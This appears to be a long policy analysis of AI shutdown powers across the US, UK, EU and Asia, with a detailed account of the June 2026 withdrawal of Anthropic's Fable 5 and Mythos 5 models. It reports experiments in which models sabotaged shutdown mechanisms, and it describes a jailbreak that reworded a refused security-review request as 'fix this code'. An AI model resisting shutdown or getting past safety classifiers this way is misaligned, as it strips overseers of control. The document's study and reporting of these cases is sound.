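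In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, including one to shut down data centres when national security was at risk. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system was still available or being developed elsewhere.

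That is a good argument against relying on a national switch to contain a model running all over the world. It is weaker in the case Sobel's clause described, where an AI system in a data centre is helping to bring down an essential service. Stopping that system could end the attack even if copies existed abroad. But if the attack came from a foreign data centre, the government would be right that a British switch would be of little use.

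Government amendments to the same bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would also let the Secretary of State direct an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's goods or services where their use creates a risk to national security. The wording looks broad enough to cover, for example, an electricity company's use of a foreign AI model. Such a direction would stop that company using the model but leave it running for everyone else.

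These vendor directions involve more procedure than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary of State would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier beforehand, give reasons, and allow a reasonable period for compliance. But the Secretary of State could skip the consultation and the reasons on national security grounds, and could order the recipient to keep the direction's existence secret. The American bill, by contrast, includes a duty to notify users.

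In October the UK government added provisions specifically on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspections could supply the evidence for a shutdown, but the power to inspect does not include the power to order one.

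### The EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The customer appoints the overseer. The Act does not define a safe state. What counts as one may be obvious for software that ranks job applicants, but it is much less obvious for an agent halfway through a batch of payments.

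Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk. Perez notes that the supplier writes those instructions and that the Act gives deployers no independent way to discover the risk. A bank that suspends a faulty credit model also cannot stop other banks from using it.

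Public authorities' powers come from product-safety law. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. These powers mainly govern what companies may sell. They apply to systems already in use only because the Act defines "recall" to include disabling a system or taking it out of service.

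Frontier models fall under a separate provision, Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which allows the European Commission to have the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Signatories to an accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to withdraw a model if they themselves decide that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

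Under the Act, deployers must inform suppliers and authorities, and suppliers must inform distributors and deployers, but none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped. Serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death and 2 days in some of the most serious cases.

Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. If a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, that firm becomes the legal provider. The original developer must then cooperate and give the new provider the technical access it needs to comply with the Act, but has no specific duty to help it stop the system, even if the developer still runs the model.

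An Article 79 order implies a condition for lifting it, because a company that has corrected the breach has a clear argument for returning to the market. No such condition is implied when a system was dangerous despite having always complied with the rules.

Much of this has yet to take effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) in the National Law Review. Those duties include the stop button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend.

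### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user of "intelligent information technology" to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

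But the law doesn't require anyone to build the switch. The Minister of Science and ICT may specify what an emergency shutdown should involve and may recommend that companies adopt it. A company could therefore receive a valid request that it cannot carry out, and might well argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the minister, after an investigation, to order a company to stop or correct a violation. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

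Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail first. For systems already running when the law took effect, a transitional rule gives companies 12 or 18 months to comply, but lets the state demand a suspension in the meantime if it decides a system poses a risk of serious harm. That rule and Korea's are the only risk-based triggers Perez found that don't depend on the company's judgement.

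China's rules focus on information. Under measures from 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Measures for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, go a little further, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. The provider must also notify users before ending a service, which few of the other laws require.

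### The wider survey

Perez surveyed forty laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies on AI governance. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two each from China and Korea, and one from Vietnam. Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four require stopping a service, a flow of content or a customer's right to use the system.

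Seven out of forty somewhat overstates the gap. The forty include thirteen state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately, and about ten voluntary documents. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry and leaving out the voluntary documents gives roughly seven out of seventeen. The survey also leaves out general laws a government might use against an AI company, such as the export controls behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic, or the Texas law on cutting power to data centres. The finding that only three instruments reach a running system doesn't depend on how the rest are counted.

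The voluntary documents mostly concern what happens before release. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below defined thresholds. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also provide for delaying or withholding models, but Perez found nothing in those policies about stopping a model already in use.

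A pause in development can cover only part of the work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommends audits and internal controls but has no provision for halting a system.

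None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey provides for stopping an agent at several points at once, and none in force is addressed to the companies that supply the computing hardware or electricity. No instrument fully sets out what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume. Perez found no rule on who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

The table compares the main shutdown powers. A dash means that the shutdown provisions contain no rule on the point.

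| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Sobel's clause (UK) | AI Act (EU) | Intelligent Informatization Act (South Korea) | AI law (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in the House | No Commons vote; government opposed | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Law | Law |
| Who may order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models; deployers for their own use | Head of any central government agency | Responsible state agency |
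| On what evidence | A defined incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | For national authorities, a finding of risk or of a breach | Imminent harm to life or body | A serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm |
| How fast | No deadline for the stop itself | No deadline, but a secure channel and regular drills | Up to 15 working days under Article 79 | — | "Promptly", for developers and providers |
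| Who is told | Users and operators where practicable; Congress | Parliament, within seven days | Suppliers, distributors, deployers and authorities, in a chain | — | The authorities |
| Who bears the loss | — | High Court may order compensation after enforcement action | — | — | — |
| What permits a restart | — | A post-mortem and preventive measures, for data centres only | No explicit rule; correcting the breach, by implication | — | No explicit rule; the agency may require a reassessment |

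## Why do so many proposals stop at the mechanism, and does it matter?

Public debate about stopping AI systems is mostly about the shutdown mechanism. President Trump, for example, gave the reassurance that we "always have something to stop them", Axios reported. Bills usually go beyond the mechanism, but most still don't address losses or restart.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arguing that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Their white paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Both complaints can be true, since a bill can require a switch and name somebody to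 order its use without working out the engineering or the procedure.

### Four possible explanations

Direct evidence supports only one explanation for why legislators stop at the mechanism, which is that they leave the detail to an agency. Three other explanations are inferences from how sponsors, campaigners and critics talk. The switch metaphor may lead people to think of a shutdown as a device rather than a decision, a short demand may hold a coalition together, and legislators may keep emergency powers vague on purpose.

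The AI Kill Switch Act leaves CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to set specific rules on which companies, models and incidents the law would cover, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop objects that this gives the agency "far too much discretion". Delegation is normal for a technical subject, because an agency can usually update a rule faster than Congress can amend a law. But delegation explains only part of the gap, because the bill doesn't require CISA or anyone else to write rules on compensation or restart. Alex Sobel's clause in Britain also left the detail to regulations, but it required them to cover the reopening of data centres.

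The metaphor explanation comes from Perez, who argues that "kill switch" misdescribes stopping by making it seem mechanical and binary, a single act that takes a machine from running to not running. People who picture a switch will tend to ask whether it works before they ask who may use it. Fiction may encourage this. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, says science-fiction scenarios inspired the bill, and describes one in which an AI disables air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers. The danger in a story like that is obvious, so nobody needs a rule about what evidence justifies a shutdown.

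Press reports called the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 a "kill switch" policy, although they were voluntary and involved no switch. PYMNTS's *AI Firms Agree to ‘Kill Switch’ Policy, Raising Concerns and Questions* quoted Camden Swita of the software company New Relic, who thought the term odd for what was "just a soft pact". Adnan Masood, of the technology company UST, asked who would decide what counted as an unacceptable risk.

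None of this shows that the metaphor caused anybody to leave something out. In the bill's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu asks for both kill switches and "clear authority and process". The bill has an appeal route and a duty to preserve records, so its drafters considered more than the device. California's S.B. 1047 and Sobel's clause give more detail about the decision and don't use the term "kill switch", which may be significant, but two examples are too few to tell.

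A short demand could also hold together people who want different things. One group endorsing Lieu's bill praises it as a way to let American AI accelerate. Another, ControlAI, calls it a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The supporters also describe the trigger differently:

- The Alliance for Secure AI expects the government to act when a serious incident occurs.
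- Americans for Responsible Innovation expects it to act when a system in use poses a credible risk of catastrophe.
- ControlAI expects it to act when AI systems threaten national security.

Only the first matches the bill's emergency power, which requires an incident to have already happened. Arguing over the exact trigger might have driven away some supporters, whereas the basic demand is very popular. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Moran, the bill's cosponsor, said the issue needed "achievable policy".

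But neither the sponsors nor the groups in the announcement say they left anything out to build a coalition, and the British case suggests that detail doesn't necessarily drive supporters away. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with Sobel on his clause, which drew support from MPs of several parties despite its detail. The clause never came to a vote, though, so it was only a mild test.

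Deliberate vagueness is the explanation with the least support. The sponsors don't say they were vague on purpose, and parts of the bill are exact, such as its thresholds for deaths and economic damage. Other parts are open-ended, including the power to order any action proportionate to the incident. South Korea's emergency power is broader still. A broad trigger makes sense because nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might become dangerous. That difficulty is a poor reason to leave out an expiry date, which can be set without foreseeing the incident. Perez's own proposal for an emergency power would have each order lapse after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

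### The case for building the switch first

A serious argument for starting with the mechanism is that a shutdown order achieves nothing if nobody can carry it out, and a mechanism takes longer to produce than an order. Officials can sometimes find legal authority within days. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its public release. During an emergency, engineers are much less likely to be able to devise and test a way to stop a system spread across several companies' servers.

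The same controls can serve many rules. A developer that can suspend one account, disable one capability or stop inference altogether could comply with most orders a legislature might later authorise. Legislators may also write better procedures after seeing a few real incidents. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents need different switches, so a detailed procedure written for one kind of incident could hinder the response to another.

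A lawful order affects more people than it needs to when a company lacks the technical means to apply it narrowly. The June order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call, so it cut off everyone. Whether or not the order was justified, such a check would have let American customers keep their access.

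A capable system also may not stop when told. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, that covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types, most models became more likely to resist.

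These situations were artificial, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks found a much lower rate of about 16%. Even that would be too high for a safety control, and Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Perez dislikes the switch metaphor, but the article's first proposed reform is a duty to maintain the capacity to stop. This duty would apply to every party that controls a point where an agent could be halted.

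Colgan and colleagues give an example of an official who has the authority to order a shutdown but not the means to carry it out. Permission to cut a data centre's power wouldn't help if nobody could find the hardware running an escaped system. On-site backup power could also defeat the order. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. But the white paper also lists legal and institutional uncertainty among the obstacles, so engineering alone wouldn't solve the problem.

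### What happens to a switch without rules

Klaassen and Frazier consider a kill switch without clear rules dangerous, and Perez's account of June 2026 illustrates why. A government that wants to stop a model, and knows that the developer can do it, will use whatever law is available. That June, the government used export control law, which governs which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes this use of the law as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

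The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein drew a similar lesson in Lawfare. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Lieu's office evidently agrees in part, since it complained in its announcement that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill's sponsors want both to make companies build the switch and to have a proper law under which to order its use.

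Officials may well borrow export law again, as they did for June's improvised order. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, saw export controls as a way to restrain AI companies, though one official's view isn't government policy. A borrowed law also provides only a limited set of measures, which may not suit the problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants the government to have intermediate options.

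The capability-first argument is right that mechanisms are necessary and that some take a long time to build. Its assumption that procedure can safely follow later is weaker, because officials may use the switch in the meantime. A better switch makes shutdowns easier to order, which makes the missing rules more important. Lawyers can write rules on evidence, losses and restart while engineers build the controls. The main drawback is political, since agreeing on those rules could delay or block a bill that would otherwise pass.

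### What was missing in past incidents

Perez tested a version of this dispute on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 separately, giving both the same summary and up to eight reports for each incident. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

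Perez fixed the coding questions before the models began, but set the rules for resolving their disagreements after both had finished. Perez did this after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents and before applying the rules to the whole set. The models gave the same answer for about 80% of the retained incidents when asked what had stopped the system, but for only about 60% when asked whether a stop would have been feasible.

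In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, the study found no stop at all. In one, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child in 2016, then resumed its patrol. Institutions brought about most of the 241 stops that did occur:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
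| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, acting in real time | 32 |

The 80% figure isn't an estimate of how often people fail to stop dangerous AI, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The figure also depends on how a stop is defined. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but a withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count under the coding rules. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, did count. The two cases look much alike, and more cases would count as stops under a more generous rule. However, Perez resolved most contested cases in favour of finding a stop, and resolving them the other way would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%.

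The study then assessed whether the system could have been stopped in each incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The study classified this gap as legal if a practical way of stopping the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use, and as technical if someone would first have had to invent or build the means.

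COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, is Perez's example of a legal gap. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. The mall robot is an example of a technical gap.

Of the 632 gaps, 506 (about 80%) were legal and 126 were technical. The share of incidents without a stop was also about 80%, by coincidence. The proportions vary greatly with the kind of harm and the kind of system, and the table sorts the same 632 incidents by each.

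| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By type of system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The high legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule automatically counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Leaving those incidents out reduces the legal share from 80% to 67%, and recoding them all as technical would reduce it to 41%. When Perez recoded as technical only the 78 cases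 that the rule had settled after the models disagreed, the share fell to 68%. According to the coding scheme itself, reliably screening such content before it spreads isn't technically feasible, so some readers would classify many of these cases differently.

The figures for physical harm and agentic systems give some support to the capability-first view. When nobody stopped a robot or a self-driving car, lack of authority was seldom the reason. Perez hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, and the models classified autonomy and type of harm less reliably than they identified what had stopped a system. But the contrast is probably too large for modest coding errors to explain.

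The study gives weaker support to the switches that current bills would require. Its "agentic" category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and only six of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involved software agents. Perez's main examples also lacked better detection technology rather than an off switch. The mall robot needed a better way to detect the child, and a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016, killing its driver, needed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. A remote shutdown would probably have come too late in both cases, because no person or machine had detected the danger in time.

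The 340 unused stops are a problem for both views, because the means and the authority to act were both present. There may have been no duty to act, no reason to act, or no clear sign that it was time. The number is uncertain, because the two models often disagreed about companies that could have shut down their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. Where no other rule decided the case, Perez counted it as an unused stop. A stricter reading would count some of these cases as legal gaps.

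Agentic systems weren't harder to stop overall. In the database, 32% of them were stopped, compared with 18% of non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines pose greater risks. The resistance that worries safety researchers appeared in only two incidents. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political claim into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The snapshot predates the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

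## What happened when the US government had two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Both models were available again within three weeks. Congress had written no procedure for such a case, so officials and the company improvised most of the process.

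### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. The company had said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the public without safeguards.

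Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after the two failed to agree on military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a second dispute, in which Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved to receive an earlier Mythos model. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

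Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, while testing Fable 5, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

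The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". Anthropic left them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

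Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered non-citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, but not lawful permanent residents.

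The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. It had little choice with a public service, since each foreign user it missed could have exposed it to penalties. A complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing.

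### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, even though the alarm had been about a bypass in Fable 5. This was possibly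 because officials could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, citing commitments that Anthropic had made about security and future releases. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 had also ended, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to its other partners at home and abroad.

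### An export rule for a model that stays put

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses these letters to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

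Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence under the first rule, because BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

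The main legal dispute is whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Fable's weights stayed on the servers when a customer in Paris sent a question and received an answer. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government relies on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country.

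Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. The user never sees the model's weights, design or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power, though Congress sometimes legislates only to remove a doubt.

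Commerce has two possible replies. The first involves distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models, so Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology a little at a time. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs.

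The other reply is that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyberattack tool might qualify. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking, so, as Rozenshtein points out, a ban on all foreign use would need a further justification, namely that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. On this theory, whether the order was legal depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

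The order was also much broader than the regulation's stated concern about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for that concern, given the models' reported capabilities. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use the concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the model weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of those affected. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick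 lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's guardrails, and he described the result as a working cyber weapon. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls.

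Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that Friday night, described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company's later post added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

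Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and described the experiment in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

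That last claim is overstated, because rewording the request did get past a refusal. Anthropic calls the result a borderline case. It had set the classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the technique got past only the blocks in that margin.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but it is less informative about what else the technique could do. Flaws that GPT-5.5 can find are too easy to show whether a jailbroken Fable would also find difficult ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them could be a real security risk.

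In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a direct test of this. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not. Somebody who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable and the reported technique, and testers would compare the result with attempts using the two weaker models.

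Sacks is probably right that Amodei declined to pull the model. Anthropic hasn't denied it in its public statements, and Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawal. The charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to assess. The company needed until late June to train and test the new classifier, so its only real option under a 90-minute deadline was to switch the models off. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer can currently build.

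The government may have had evidence that it didn't share. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, while Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling concerned a different department and decision, so it doesn't show that the June order was retaliation. The government also reviewed a new OpenAI model that month, which suggests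 its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

### What officials improvised, and what still has no rule

Lutnick signed the order, but the warning behind it went from a company's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, four members of Congress had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to one of the two laws it cited (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Kessler told the committee that BIS still had these tools, so a future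 Commerce Secretary could act alone in the same way.

Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers there have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. The members of Congress asked for the technical evaluations and asked whether models still on sale had the same capability. No rule defined how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify an order, and Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

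The shutdown took less than five hours from the letter's arrival. Officials, not a regulation, set the earlier 90-minute deadline. No rule required them to consider a narrower step first, such as suspending only Fable's help with computer security or giving Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check.

BIS addresses "is informed" letters to one company, and it did not have to warn that company's customers. The customers learned of the order from Anthropic as they lost access, and the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. The ban also applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards.

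Nobody had decided in advance who would pay for losses from the withdrawal. Anthropic and its customers each absorbed their own, and the company's October share prospectus lists government actions as a risk to its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

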